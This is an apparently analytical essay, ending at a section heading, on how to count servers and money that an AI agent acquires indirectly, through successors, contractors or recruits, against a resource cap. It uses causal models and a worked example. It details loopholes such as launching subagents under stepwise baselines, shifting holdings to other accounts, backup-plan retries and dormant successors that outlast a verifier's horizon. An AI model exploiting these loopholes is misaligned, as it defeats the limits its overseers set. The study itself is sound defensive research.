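# Causal and counterfactual attribution of indirectly acquired resources to an AI agent

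## The problem, the formal tools and a worked case

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, often many in a row, with little supervision. One way to limit such an agent is to cap the resources it may gather, such as the servers it may rent or the money it may hold. Attribution of indirectly acquired resources is the problem of deciding what counts towards the cap when the resources end up with a person or program other than the agent. The agent may launch a second program, a *successor*, that rents servers in its own account. It may also pay a person, a *contractor*, to rent them, or persuade a *recruit* to rent them without pay. In each case the agent stays within a cap on its own holdings, even though the servers have been rented. A counting rule must set the *charge*, the number of units counted against the agent's cap.

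This can happen even when an agent isn't trying to cheat. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives ordinary reasons for creating sub-agents, chiefly that a specialised helper may be more efficient, and notes that an agent could get one by calling a copy of itself or by training another program. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that an agent can have reason to promote the resources of its copies, and of other agents whose objectives are close enough to its own. If so, servers in a successor's account may be nearly as useful to the agent as servers in its own.

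Research on low-impact AI has already encountered this gap. The field tries to build systems that finish a task while changing little else in the world, so it needs to measure how much an action changes. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call some of the proposed measures indexical because they score a change by what the agent itself can now achieve. Drawing on an argument by Stuart Armstrong, they report that an agent can evade an indexical measure that discourages it from gaining ability by creating a subagent that gains the ability instead. The subagent must be outside the agent's control when it begins to act, since otherwise its actions count as the agent's own. A human whom the agent persuades to act for it can fill the same role. Measures of the state of the world do not have this gap, because they ignore who caused that state.

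A cap on the agent's own holdings is indexical in the same sense. One could cap the world's total holdings instead, but then every server that anybody rented would count against the agent's allowance, and the agent would have a reason to stop other people from renting. Naiff and Goel describe an incentive of this kind, which they call the interference problem, for agents penalized whenever the world departs from its initial state. A usable rule has to lie between the two caps, which requires identifying the resources that other parties hold because of the agent.

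### World model, specification and verifier

The phrase "because of the agent" needs a setting in which it has a definite meaning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) provides one in its family of approaches for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee comes from three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the agent's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* formally states which effects are acceptable, and here it consists mainly of the cap. The *verifier* proves, relative to the world model, either that the agent meets the specification or that its probability of failing is below some bound.

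Suppose an agent proposes to email a contractor. The world model predicts what may follow, including the rental of thirty servers. The specification determines whether each outcome would comply with the cap. The verifier checks the proposal against both, and the email is sent only if it passes. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that without a world model, one can verify only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. That would be enough to stop an agent from issuing a 101st rental command, but it would not help with the email, which contains no rental command.

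The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved over those steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. Indirect acquisition tends to involve more steps, and to run through people and markets, where models are weakest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area, with the caveat that they are still hard to construct.

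For a resource cap, the most useful feature of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework is that a specification can include "causal counterfactual queries". An example is whether the recruit would have rented servers if the agent had never written to him. Much AI safety research uses a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, to specify desired behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that reward functions typically cannot express such queries. Their one restriction is that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system has nothing left to optimise. A cap fits this restriction well, because an agent that holds 99 units under a cap of 100 does not satisfy the specification any better by going down to 60.

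They also require the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate those effects conservatively. If a contractor might rent 20 to 35 servers, the model should assume 35. This works when a rule only adds quantities, but when it also subtracts some, overapproximating all of them does not overapproximate the charge. For example, if the charge excludes whatever the recruit would have gathered anyway, a high estimate of that amount makes the charge smaller, so the conservative choice is a low estimate.

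The paper does mention caps on computing power. In one of its examples, an AI system manages a data centre with many tenants, and the specification includes legal compliance "with e.g. compute caps". This precedent is weaker than it looks. The AI system allocates computing power to others, and its world model consists of isolated tenants, resource allocation and cryptographically secured hardware, so a ledger can show who has what. The example doesn't cover a tenant who asks another to rent more on its behalf.

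### What counts as a resource, and as holding it

The specification has to define which resources it counts before any rule can produce a number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation as resources that may support an agent's objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) picks out money, energy and computing as all-purpose resources, which make an agent more effective whatever its ends. The shorter list suits a cap better because holdings of each resource on it can be added together. Information is harder to total because an agent that sends a file to its successor still has the file, so adding their holdings counts it twice. Human cooperation is more awkward still because, if it is a resource, a recruit is counted once as the holder of some servers and again as something the agent has acquired.

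Even a well-chosen unit is only a proxy for what worries people, the agent's power to get its way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes resources from this power. More resources do not automatically improve outcomes, and power, as Turner and colleagues formally define it, is not simply a count of the resources or actions available. Knowing that an agent is capped at 100 servers therefore tells us little about how much it can do with them.

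Holding is harder to define than the unit. If a data centre owns a server, a contractor rents it and the agent's program runs on it, all three have some claim to be its holder. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, discusses the A-corp, a corporate form that AI entities control and whose resources they depend on to pursue their goals. The company would own everything, so a cap on what the agent owns would count nothing. A cap on what the agent controls would count the company's property and the servers of any successor that takes the agent's orders, but not those of a successor that acts alone. The definition of holding therefore partly determines which resources are attributed to the agent, before any causal analysis.

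The boundary is blurrier when people are involved. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman considers a penalty for leaving behind sub-agents that nobody can stop, and observes that the penalty needs a definition of "sub-agent originally created by the agent" with as few loopholes as possible. His example of the difficulty is a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidises. Its members build petrol engines for fun, and the engines then go into the agent's cars. Holtman asks whether the agent has the right to disband the club when someone presses the agent's stop button. A cap on resources also requires deciding whether engines still on the club's shelf count as the agent's.

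The case below avoids these problems by stipulating that a unit is one server for the period the cap covers, and that a party holds the units in its own account.

### Variables, interventions and counterfactuals

The usual formal tool for "what if" questions is the structural causal model. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives a compact account of it, and he is also a contributing author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper. Such a model consists of variables and of equations that say how each variable gets its value from others. Three variables are enough for an order to a contractor:

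- *O* is 1 if the agent places the order and 0 if it does not.
- *C* is 1 if the contractor acts and 0 if he does not.
- *S* is the number of servers he rents.

The equations are O = U, C = O and S = 30 × C. *U* stands for whatever outside the model determines whether the agent orders. Halpern calls such outside variables exogenous and the ones with equations endogenous. The value of *U* determines all the others. If U = 1, the agent orders, the contractor acts and S is 30. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so C = O sets *C* from *O* but not *O* from *C*.

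An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. If O = 0 replaces O = U, the contractor does nothing and S is 0. If C = 0 replaces C = O instead, as if the contractor had fallen ill, S is again 0 but O is still 1, meaning the order was sent but not filled. Intervening on C therefore differs from learning its value, since someone who knows the equations and only learns that the contractor did nothing will conclude that there was no order.

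A *counterfactual* applies an intervention to a particular run of events. One keeps the exogenous variables at their actual values, makes the intervention, and solves the equations again. The actual values matter if, for example, the contractor might have his own reason to rent the same servers. Let V be 1 if he has that reason and 0 if he doesn't, and let either the order or his own reason be enough for him to act, so that C = max(O, V). Halpern's model of a forest fire, in which either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the blaze, has the same form. Suppose the agent placed the order and the contractor rented 30 servers. Without the order, S would have been 0 if V was 0 and 30 if V was 1, but a log of orders and rentals looks the same in both cases.

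The choice of variables matters as much as their values. Suppose that the agent would have placed the order tomorrow had it not done so today. The three-variable model cannot represent that fact. A larger model splits the order in two, with O₁ for today and O₂ for tomorrow, and adds the equations O₂ = 1 − O₁ and C = max(O₁, O₂). Setting O₁ to 0 now makes O₂ equal to 1, and the contractor still rents his 30 servers, provided that the count takes place after tomorrow. In the smaller model the same intervention gives no servers, even though the two models match on everything that actually happened.

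Halpern accepts this dependence. His definition of cause, like others built on structural equations, is relative to a model, and two closely related models can give opposite verdicts without either being the "right" one. He regards this as a feature because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world. That is reasonable for a court or a philosopher but more troubling for a cap, because whoever chooses the variables has some influence over the charge, and that may be the agent's developer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide, and they give one of the higher ranks to probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. The auditors would have to look for missing variables as well as check that the equations are accurate.

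In the formal appendix to their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a transition function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Such a function gives the likely results of an action, but it can leave a counterfactual about a particular run undetermined. Suppose it gives the contractor a one-half chance of renting 30 servers whether or not the agent orders them. One contractor who fits these probabilities tosses a coin and rents on heads, regardless of the order. Another tosses a coin and rents on heads if there is an order, but on tails if there is none. Both contractors have the same transition probabilities, yet in a run where the agent ordered and the servers arrived, the first would have rented them without the order and the second would not have.

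A specification with only the transition function can compare averages, which here are 15 servers with the order and 15 without it, but it cannot determine what this order did on this occasion. Halpern keeps his equations deterministic and puts the unknown factors into the exogenous variables, so the counterfactual has an answer. A cap that relies on questions about single runs needs equations of that kind, but the published formal definition of a guaranteed-safe system does not require them.

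### The worked case

The following case is invented. The cap is 100 units, and four parties hold units by the end of the period.

| Holder | What the agent did | Units held | Units held if the agent had not done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Bought them | 40 | 0 |
| Successor | Launched the program | 50 | 0 |
| Contractor | Placed an order today | 30 | 30, since the agent would have placed the same order the next day |
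| Recruit | Persuaded him, without pay | 20 | 12, from a private plan that he dropped |
| Total | | 140 | |

The zeros in the first two rows assume the simplest reading of the facts, in which nobody else would have bought the agent's 40 units and, without a launch, there would be no successor to gather 50. The contractor's row uses the two-order model above. In the last case, the recruit would have had 12 units for his own purposes without the agent's persuasion, and he now has 20 for the agent's.

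The simplest rule counts only what the agent itself holds. The charge is then 40, so the agent appears to have 60 units to spare. This rule needs no causal model or guess about anyone's intentions, and an auditor can check it by reading one account. But its error can be arbitrarily large. If the successor had gathered 5,000 units instead of 50, the charge would still be 40. An agent could also reduce its charge to zero by moving its own purchases into the successor's account.

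The four holdings total 140, which is 40 over the cap. The agent and the successor together hold 90, which is within the cap. So once the successor's units count in full, compliance depends on how much of the contractor's and the recruit's holdings also counts. Adding only the contractor's 30 would bring the total to 120, and adding only the recruit's 20 would bring it to 110.

### Two ways to get the charge wrong

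*Over-attribution* means counting resources against the agent that should not be counted, and *under-attribution* means leaving out resources that should be. If an agent is answerable for a program it launched to gather servers, the direct count of 40 is an under-attribution of at least 50. The full count of 140 looks like over-attribution, because 12 of the recruit's units would have existed without any agent.

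Whether it really is depends on what the cap is for. If the cap is meant to limit how many servers the agent *adds* to the world's stock, the 12 units should not be charged to the agent, and 140 is too high by 12. If it is meant to limit how many servers are working towards the agent's ends, all 20 count, because the recruit's original 12 were going to serve a project of his own and now serve the agent's. A rule that leaves them out then under-attributes by 12. A specification of only "no more than 100 units" leaves the purpose open, and causal analysis cannot settle it because the facts are the same under both readings.

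Under-attribution defeats the cap, and an agent that plans ahead can look for gaps in the counting rule that let it acquire more servers than the limit allows. Over-attribution wastes allowance that the agent could have put to legitimate use, and it can also distort how the agent deals with people. If all the holdings of anyone it persuades count against its cap, the agent has a reason to talk to nobody, or to make sure that the people it does talk to have as little as possible. Safety engineers will usually prefer to err towards over-attribution, in keeping with the advice to overapproximate effects, but at the extreme this leads back to the cap on the whole world's holdings.

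### Earlier proposals

A few searches of preprints found no work that applies a causal definition to a resource cap, but they were far too limited to show that none exists.

The nearest precedent is another paper by Holtman, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which equips an agent with three safety interlocks, mechanisms that stop a machine when certain conditions hold. One of them stops the agent when a measure of its ability to achieve its goals rises above a fixed maximum. Holtman treats this ability as a generic measure of power, whether the power comes from intelligence, many resources or something else. Since the measure is a forecast of how well the agent will do, it ought to rise when a successor or a recruit gathers servers that help the agent's goal, whoever holds them. In that respect it is better than the direct count, but it ought to rise just as much when the price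 of servers falls or a stranger's project happens to help. The interlock limits power from every source without identifying which part the agent brought about. It also doesn't account for units that the agent gathers but has no use for.

More recent work treats resource limits and causal attribution separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the platform on which agents run limit how many sub-agents can be active at once and how many resources they can consume. Such limits would cover a successor on the same platform but not a contractor who rents servers elsewhere. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists resource budgets for agents and the causal tracing of failures across many agents as separate open problems, and does not connect them.

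Legal scholarship has long had a vocabulary for delegation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes two circumstances in which the law lets a human agent appoint a subagent. Either the principal consents, or there is an emergency in which the agent and principal cannot communicate and the agent has to protect the principal's interests. These rules determine whether an appointment was proper, but not how many of the subagent's servers should be attributed to the agent. Even a proper appointment can put an agent over its cap.

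Every rule that charges an agent for a successor also depends on detecting the successor. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* noted a lack of methods for telling when an agent has created a sub-agent. A verifier that does not know the successor exists will leave its 50 units out of the charge.

The closest thing to a ready-made rule is in an appendix on harm in the guaranteed-safe AI paper. It says that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level fixed in advance, and if some alternative event would have led to a better one. Replacing harm done with units gathered, and the default with an agreed alternative course of events, gives something close to a charging rule for resources. Dalrymple and colleagues do not make that substitution. They also warn that the test of causation they use to define harm, which is based only on what would have happened had the event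 been different, is simpler than the actual definition.

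## Charging the difference the agent makes

Dalrymple and colleagues' simpler test is the but-for test. An act is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In a structural causal model, the test is a counterfactual in which the intervention removes the act. The agent's launch of the successor is a but-for cause of the successor's 50 units, since without the launch there would be none.

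A yes-or-no test of causation suits an event, such as a window breaking, better than a quantity, such as a number of servers. The recruit holds 20 units and would have held 12 without the agent's persuasion. The persuasion is therefore a but-for cause of his holding 20 units but not of his holding at least 12, so the verdict depends on how one words the outcome. We can avoid this problem by charging the agent the difference between the units that exist on the actual run and the units that would have existed without its act. For the recruit, that is 20 − 12 = 8.

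Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use nearly the same quantity, the *total counterfactual effect* of an alternative action. It is the probability that an outcome would have occurred under that action, given everything observed on the actual run, minus 1 if the outcome did occur and 0 if it did not. In a follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), the same group replaces probabilities with expected values, which is the form a cap needs:

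total counterfactual effect = E[Y under the alternative action, given the actual run] − Y on the actual run

Let *Y* be the number of units held, and let the alternative action be to leave the recruit alone. The effect is then −8, and the charge is its negative, 8. The expectation matters when the actual run doesn't settle what would have happened under the alternative. If the recruit had only an even chance of carrying out his private plan, he would have held 6 units on average, and the charge would be 14. Both papers are about accountability for outcomes such as a patient's death, so using the formula to meter resources extends their work.

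One advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide who owns or controls a server. If the agent moves its own 40 units into the successor's account, the direct count falls by 40, but the difference doesn't change, because the same servers exist and would not have existed without the agent. Using a shell company or a chain of five subcontractors doesn't change it either. For Holtman's hobby club, whose petrol engines end up in the agent's cars, one counts the engines that exist because of the agent, including those on the shelf, without having to define a sub-agent.

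The rule also doesn't charge the agent for servers that people would have rented anyway, so the agent has no reason to avoid those people. It can talk to the owner of 10,000 servers for as long as it likes without being charged, provided that he still has 10,000 at the end. A verifier can also calculate the difference in advance, using predicted courses of events. The rule suits a cap on how many servers the agent adds to the world's stock, but not a cap on how many work towards its ends, because it leaves out the 12 that the recruit already had.

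Totalling everybody's holdings without regard to who holds what causes some trouble, because each server the agent keeps others from acquiring reduces the agent's charge. An agent 28 units over its cap could comply by talking a stranger out of renting 28 servers. The problem is worse when supply is fixed. If a region has 1,000 servers and customers would have rented them all, an agent that takes 900 leaves the total at 1,000 and is charged nothing. Subtracting separately for each holder and counting only the increases fixes this, giving a charge of 900. In the worked case, no holder has fewer units than he would otherwise have had, so the fix changes nothing there. An agent that persuades one stranger to transfer his servers to another would now be charged for the recipient's gain, but that seems the smaller error.

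### Removing one act or the whole policy

"Without the agent" can mean removing a single act and letting the rest of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation) respond to the change. It can also mean removing the whole policy, so that the agent does nothing from start to finish. The two meanings give different results in the worked case.

| Act | Charge when one removes this act alone | Charge when one removes the whole policy |
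|---|---|---|
| Buying servers | 40 | 40 |
| Launching the successor | 50 | 50 |
| Placing today's order | 0 | 30 |
| Persuading the recruit | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 98 | 128 |
| Under a cap of 100 | passes | fails |

The two columns use the same facts and equations and differ only in the contractor's row. Without today's order, tomorrow's order would bring the same 30 units, but without the policy there would be no order on either day.

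A serious weakness of the per-act column is that a backup plan lowers the charge. Suppose the agent's policy includes a second attempt at everything, so that if it did not buy the servers today it would buy them tomorrow, and likewise with the launch and the persuasion. Then no single act makes any difference, and the charge falls from 98 to zero while the four parties still hold 140 units. Programmers routinely write software that retries a failed step, so an agent with ordinary retry logic would meet this condition by accident. Per-act charges can also be too high, because two acts that were both necessary for the same servers each get the full amount.

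Removing the agent's whole policy closes the backup-plan loophole because it removes the backup plans too. But the specification must then say what takes the agent's place. If the developer would have given the job to an employee who rented 60 servers, the world without the agent has 72 units, counting the recruit's 12. The charge drops to 140 − 72 = 68, and the agent passes. If the comparison is with an idle agent and no replacement, the charge is 128. The causal model doesn't determine which baseline to use, so the specification has to fix one in advance, much as Dalrymple and colleagues fix a default level before they define harm. An idle agent with no replacement seems the better baseline for a cap, because otherwise a developer could increase its agent's allowance by planning to do the same thing some other way.

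The longer the agent runs, the harder this baseline is to estimate. Predicting a year in which the agent had done nothing is harder than predicting what the recruit would have done this week if the agent had left him alone. Removing the whole policy also doesn't help if a third party would otherwise have placed the contractor's order. The order then has two sufficient causes, and but-for reasoning charges it to neither.

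### Effects that pass through other agents

The total effect of an act combines every route by which the act changed the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this can mislead, using sepsis treatment as an example. An AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or substitutes another. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient does badly, but would probably have done well if the AI had recommended E. E may be the better treatment, or recommending E might only have prompted the clinician to substitute a third treatment. The total effect is the same in both cases.

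Their remedy is the *agent-specific effect*, which measures how much of an action's effect travels through a chosen group, the effect agents. It uses three worlds:

1. The alternative action replaces the actual one, and everybody responds.
2. The actual run, with the action that the agent really took.
3. The action stays as it really was, but from then on the effect agents do what they would have done in the first world, and all other agents do what they did in the second.

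The effect is the probability of the outcome in the third world minus its probability in the second. Written out for a given run τ, with *N* for the effect agents and *a* for the alternative action,

cf-ASE(N, a) = P(y under the actual action and I | τ) − P(y | τ)

where "cf" stands for counterfactual and *I* is the set of interventions that force every later action to the value described under the third world. In the sepsis example the clinician is the effect agent. He behaves as though the AI had recommended E, the AI's actual recommendations stay in place, and whatever changes in the patient's outcome has come through him.

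An older tool, the path-specific effect, tries to do the same by cutting arrows in the causal graph so that only chosen paths carry influence. This works with one round of treatment, but with two, the AI's second recommendation may also change, and the analysis has to exclude that change. Fixing the second recommendation at what the AI actually recommended does this, but then the clinician in the model responds to an AI that doesn't react to him, whereas a real clinician's later choices depend on how the AI reacts to his earlier ones.

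Triantafyllou and colleagues give a case where this goes wrong. Suppose the clinician ignores recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is critical. The AI's first treatment influences him through the patient's condition, but the path-specific effect is always zero because the arrows it cuts include the one from the first treatment to the patient's next state. Restoring that arrow doesn't fix the problem, because the measure can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides anything. Measuring the AI's influence through the clinician requires comparing three worlds, and path-specific effects compare only two.

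They tested the measure in two simulations. In the first, called Graph, six agents cross a network of 13 nodes and succeed if exactly two of them finish on each of the three final nodes. Agent *i* moves at random with probability 0.05 × *i*, up to 0.3 for the sixth. From 500 failed runs, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions, each with a total counterfactual effect on success of at least 0.75. Because they knew the true causal model, they could check their estimates against the correct values for all 31 combinations of effect agents. The estimates stayed reasonably accurate when the assumed probabilities of random movement were wrong by up to 0.05, but could be far off when the researchers misspecified how chance enters the equations. They have to make an assumption about this because observed data alone do not determine the effect.

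The second simulation is the sepsis case, in which the clinician and the AI have eight possible treatments and must keep a patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier. A parameter μ sets how far the clinician trusts the AI. The researchers took 100 failed runs at each level of trust and kept 9,197 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's actions in this group also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so an AI action could look decisive largely because of how the clinician would have reacted to it. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero, as it should, when the clinician accepted all the AI's actions. The older path-specific measure stayed positive. This is good evidence that the new measure tracks influence better than the old one in this simulator, but weaker evidence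 about how large such effects are elsewhere, because the researchers kept only failed runs and actions with large total effects.

The follow-up paper divides the total effect between agents and environment. In one simulated case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have saved the patient with a probability of about 82 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6 per cent of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards and 54.4 per cent to the change in the patient's condition. A resource meter could similarly separate servers that people rent because the agent asked them to from servers that become available because the agent's purchases moved the market.

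The method also applies to the worked case, although nobody acquires anything in these experiments. In the first world, the agent says nothing to the recruit, and he rents 12 units. In the third, the agent has made its pitch, but he still rents 12. He actually rents 20, so the effect through him is 8 units, the same as the total effect. A specification with a separate limit on unpaid persuasion, say 10 units, could use this number.

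To construct the third world, the modeller needs to know what the successor would have done had the agent never launched it, which is nothing, because it wouldn't exist. But the framework assumes a fixed list of agents, so the modeller has to include the successor from the beginning, with "idle" as one of its actions. The effect through the successor is then 50 units. This is harmless in a worked example but awkward in practice, because a verifier that works in advance would have to reserve places for programs nobody has written yet.

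The two measures differ only on the contractor. In the first world, today's order is removed, so the agent orders tomorrow and the contractor rents tomorrow. In the third world, the agent orders today and not tomorrow, as it actually did, but the contractor still rents nothing today and 30 units tomorrow. He holds 30 units either way, so the effect is zero. The older method also removes today's order, but it freezes tomorrow's decision at what the agent actually did, which was not to order. The contractor then never receives an order and rents nothing, so the effect is 30 units. With this freezing, which Triantafyllou and colleagues object to, the total is 40 + 50 + 30 + 8 = 128, the whole-policy figure. With their own measure, it is 98.

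Agent-specific effects are meant to preserve feedback, which is valuable for explaining why a patient died. In this resource-meter case, the feedback is the agent's own backup plan, and preserving it lets the agent avoid the charge. These effects therefore seem better suited to describing how the agent gained its units than to setting the charge. They also do not add up to the charge, since in the sepsis runs of the follow-up paper, the sum of the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects differed from the total by as much as 95 per cent.

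### Armstrong's subagent argument

Researchers on low-impact AI faced the same choice of baseline when designing penalties that compare the current state of the world with a reference state. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes the two usual reference states. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, which amounts to removing the whole policy. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only.

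Under the inaction baseline, an agent may finish its task, collect its reward and then undo the results to get back close to the baseline, which is known as offsetting. The agent that talks a stranger out of 28 servers is doing something similar. Stepwise inaction has the advantage of removing this motive, because it resets the baseline to the current state of the world at each step. It resembles removing one act at a time, except that the agent's later policy cannot respond and, in the plain version, the comparison extends only one step ahead.

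Stuart Armstrong objects to the stepwise inaction baseline in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. He writes the penalty as a distance ρ(s, s′) between the actual state *s* and the state *s′* that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step. If the agent did nothing at that step, then in a deterministic world the two states are the same and the distance is zero. The agent can therefore build a subagent that shares its goal and do nothing from then on. The penalty is zero at every later step, whatever the subagent does and whichever distance ρ is used.

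In the server version of this example, the agent launches the successor on Monday, then idles while the successor rents ten servers a day from Tuesday to Saturday. The stepwise charge compares what the agent does each day with idling, so it is zero for those five days. It is also zero for Monday, when the agent acts, because the successor holds no servers at the end of that day. The total stepwise charge for the 50 servers is therefore zero.

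Armstrong's longer treatment, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), works through a small grid world. The agent earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty is based on how well it *could* reach a red button, an ability that stands in for power in general. If the agent is *d* moves from the red button and rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each move of delay, this ability is γᵈ. The agent builds a subagent next to itself and programs it to wait two turns and then act freely. The agent's own distance from the red button matters exactly as much as before, so even building the subagent incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline.

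The inaction baseline works better, but a subagent can still weaken it. The agent's ability starts at γ⁸, and Armstrong first considers penalizing only increases, using max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸), where d is the agent's distance from the red button. With γ at 0.9, standing three moves from the red button incurs a penalty of about 0.73 − 0.43 = 0.30. To avoid that penalty, an agent acting alone must take a long detour to the blue button. A subagent can take the short corridor right past the red button, because the penalty depends on the agent's distance and the agent hasn't moved. The subagent still can't press the red button without incurring a penalty, because the agent's ability would rise if it could get the red reward just by waiting. The penalty therefore restricts only pressing the red button, which is much weaker than restricting the ability to press it.

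Armstrong argues that adding the subagent's abilities to the formula would require defining a subagent, and that the thing passing the red button could just as well be a boulder that the agent set rolling. It makes little sense to ask what a boulder would do if it chose to turn south.

He applies the analysis to three published penalties. *Twenty billion questions*, his own earlier proposal, compares the expected values of a very large number of variables with their values in the reference state. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises the agent when it can no longer reach states that it could otherwise have reached. *Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of auxiliary goals.

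| Penalty | Can the agent build a subagent without penalty? | Does a subagent defeat the penalty under stepwise inaction? | Does it do so under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The last column follows from what each penalty measures. Twenty billion questions measures changes in the world without reference to the agent, so a change counts whoever makes it. Relative reachability refers to the agent but penalises only lost ability, and an agent with an obedient subagent has, if anything, more ability than before. Attainable utility penalises both gains and losses, and Armstrong concludes that the limit on gains is the part that fails. "Probably" and "mostly" are his judgements about a capable agent in a rich environment. He proves that a suitable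 subagent defeats the penalty under stated conditions, and gives examples of agents that meet those conditions in grid worlds.

Attainable utility fails to limit gains, which is what a resource cap is for, so a cap on what the agent *could* obtain would be vulnerable to the same failure. A count of servers is closer to the "twenty billion questions" measure with only one question. On Armstrong's analysis, such a count still works when the agent creates subagents if its baseline is inaction from the start, but fails if the baseline is updated at each step. In the worked case, inaction from the start gives the charge of 128.

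### Whether rollouts repair the stepwise baseline

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that he had attacked a version of the stepwise baseline that nobody should use, because without some way of looking ahead it misses every delayed effect, whether or not a subagent is involved. The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which compares the act followed by *k* steps of doing nothing with *k* + 1 steps of doing nothing, for every *k*, instead of comparing the states just after the act. The penalty for creating a subagent then reflects what the subagent does while the agent is idle. It did not do so in Armstrong's original example, according to the commenter, because the auxiliary goal rewarded only the agent's own pressing of the red button and the subagent never went near the button. The designer can choose auxiliary goals that a subagent is bound to affect, such as being in any state other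 than the one before the subagent was created.

Armstrong gives two answers in his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. He thinks such a goal requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. He also argues that a small penalty for creating the subagent is not enough, because the agent incurs it only once. A subagent intelligent enough to fine-tune its effects on the auxiliary goals might keep that single penalty below the penalty for almost anything else useful the agent could do. Doing nothing forever would still incur a lower penalty, but designers want the agent to do something and will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow it.

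The commenter disputed the first answer, since one only has to recognise the starting state, and partly accepted the second, agreeing that the penalty for creating the subagent has to be compared with the penalties for other acts but saying that it will reflect whatever the subagent does in the rollouts. The commenter also conceded that building a subagent can still benefit the agent. A stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises a driver for every turn of the wheel on a winding road, because doing nothing at any bend means a crash. Building a subagent avoids these repeated penalties, because it in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts at the subagent's creation. Armstrong agreed that the baseline changes in this way and took it as support for his case, because his results for the inaction baseline then apply.

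His fuller treatment adds the condition that the agent's policy in the rollout be inaction. If the rollout uses another policy, the agent can program the subagent to behave well when it sees the agent following that policy and to act freely otherwise. The subagent then behaves well in the comparison but not in reality. This fails when the rollout policy is inaction, because the subagent can't distinguish the comparison from reality if the agent is actually idle.

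The commenter has the stronger argument for a cap on servers. The verifier counts servers and does not need to recognise a subagent. If the rollout is long enough to cover the week, Monday's launch followed by idleness produces 50 servers and idleness alone produces none, so the agent is charged 50 for the launch. The successor cannot reduce that figure by fine-tuning unless it rents fewer servers. The contractor's 30 units are also included again, because the agent in the rollout does nothing tomorrow and so never places the second order. Adding up the charges for each act again gives a total of 128.

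The only part of Armstrong's objection that still holds concerns the length of the rollout. If the verifier looks 30 days ahead, the agent is charged nothing, at launch or afterwards, for a successor that stays dormant for 31. A whole-policy comparison at the end of the period would still count the successor's servers, but it could only detect a breach that had already happened. A verifier that has to approve the launch in advance is still limited by how far ahead its world model can predict.

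Readers also disagreed about what such a measure is for. In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, one commenter compared the subagent to a couple's son who breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on the son's age and much else, and the commenter expected that any robust measure would have to include such details. Another called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. The second commenter is right if a cap limits only what the agent adds to the world, because a difference in totals can be calculated without deciding who is to blame. But a developer who wants to treat a paid contractor differently from an independent volunteer will need to know more than the difference in totals.

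Later work still uses penalties of this kind. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* borrows the structure of attainable utility for a system in which auxiliary overseers flag actions that stray from a conservative baseline. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is the paper most relevant to successors. It combines five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first, a version of attainable utility fourth, and the task last. Nayebi states a theorem that covers agents which create further agents over many steps, and bounds the probability that they violate a safety property even when the system has learned each objective imperfectly. The theorem concerns shutdown, honesty and reversibility, so it does not count what the further agents acquire.

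Nayebi's reference point is a "symbolic inaction" that the agent cannot perform and that leaves the world exactly as it stands. This closes the loophole that Armstrong used, to the extent that an idle agent no longer matches the reference automatically when its subagent changes the world. But a frozen world differs from a world without the agent, because in a frozen world the recruit never carries out his private plan. A resource meter with this reference would therefore charge 20 units for him instead of 8, and 140 in all. Over a longer period it would also count servers that strangers rented for their own reasons, which brings back the interference problem.

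## Charging what the agent actually caused

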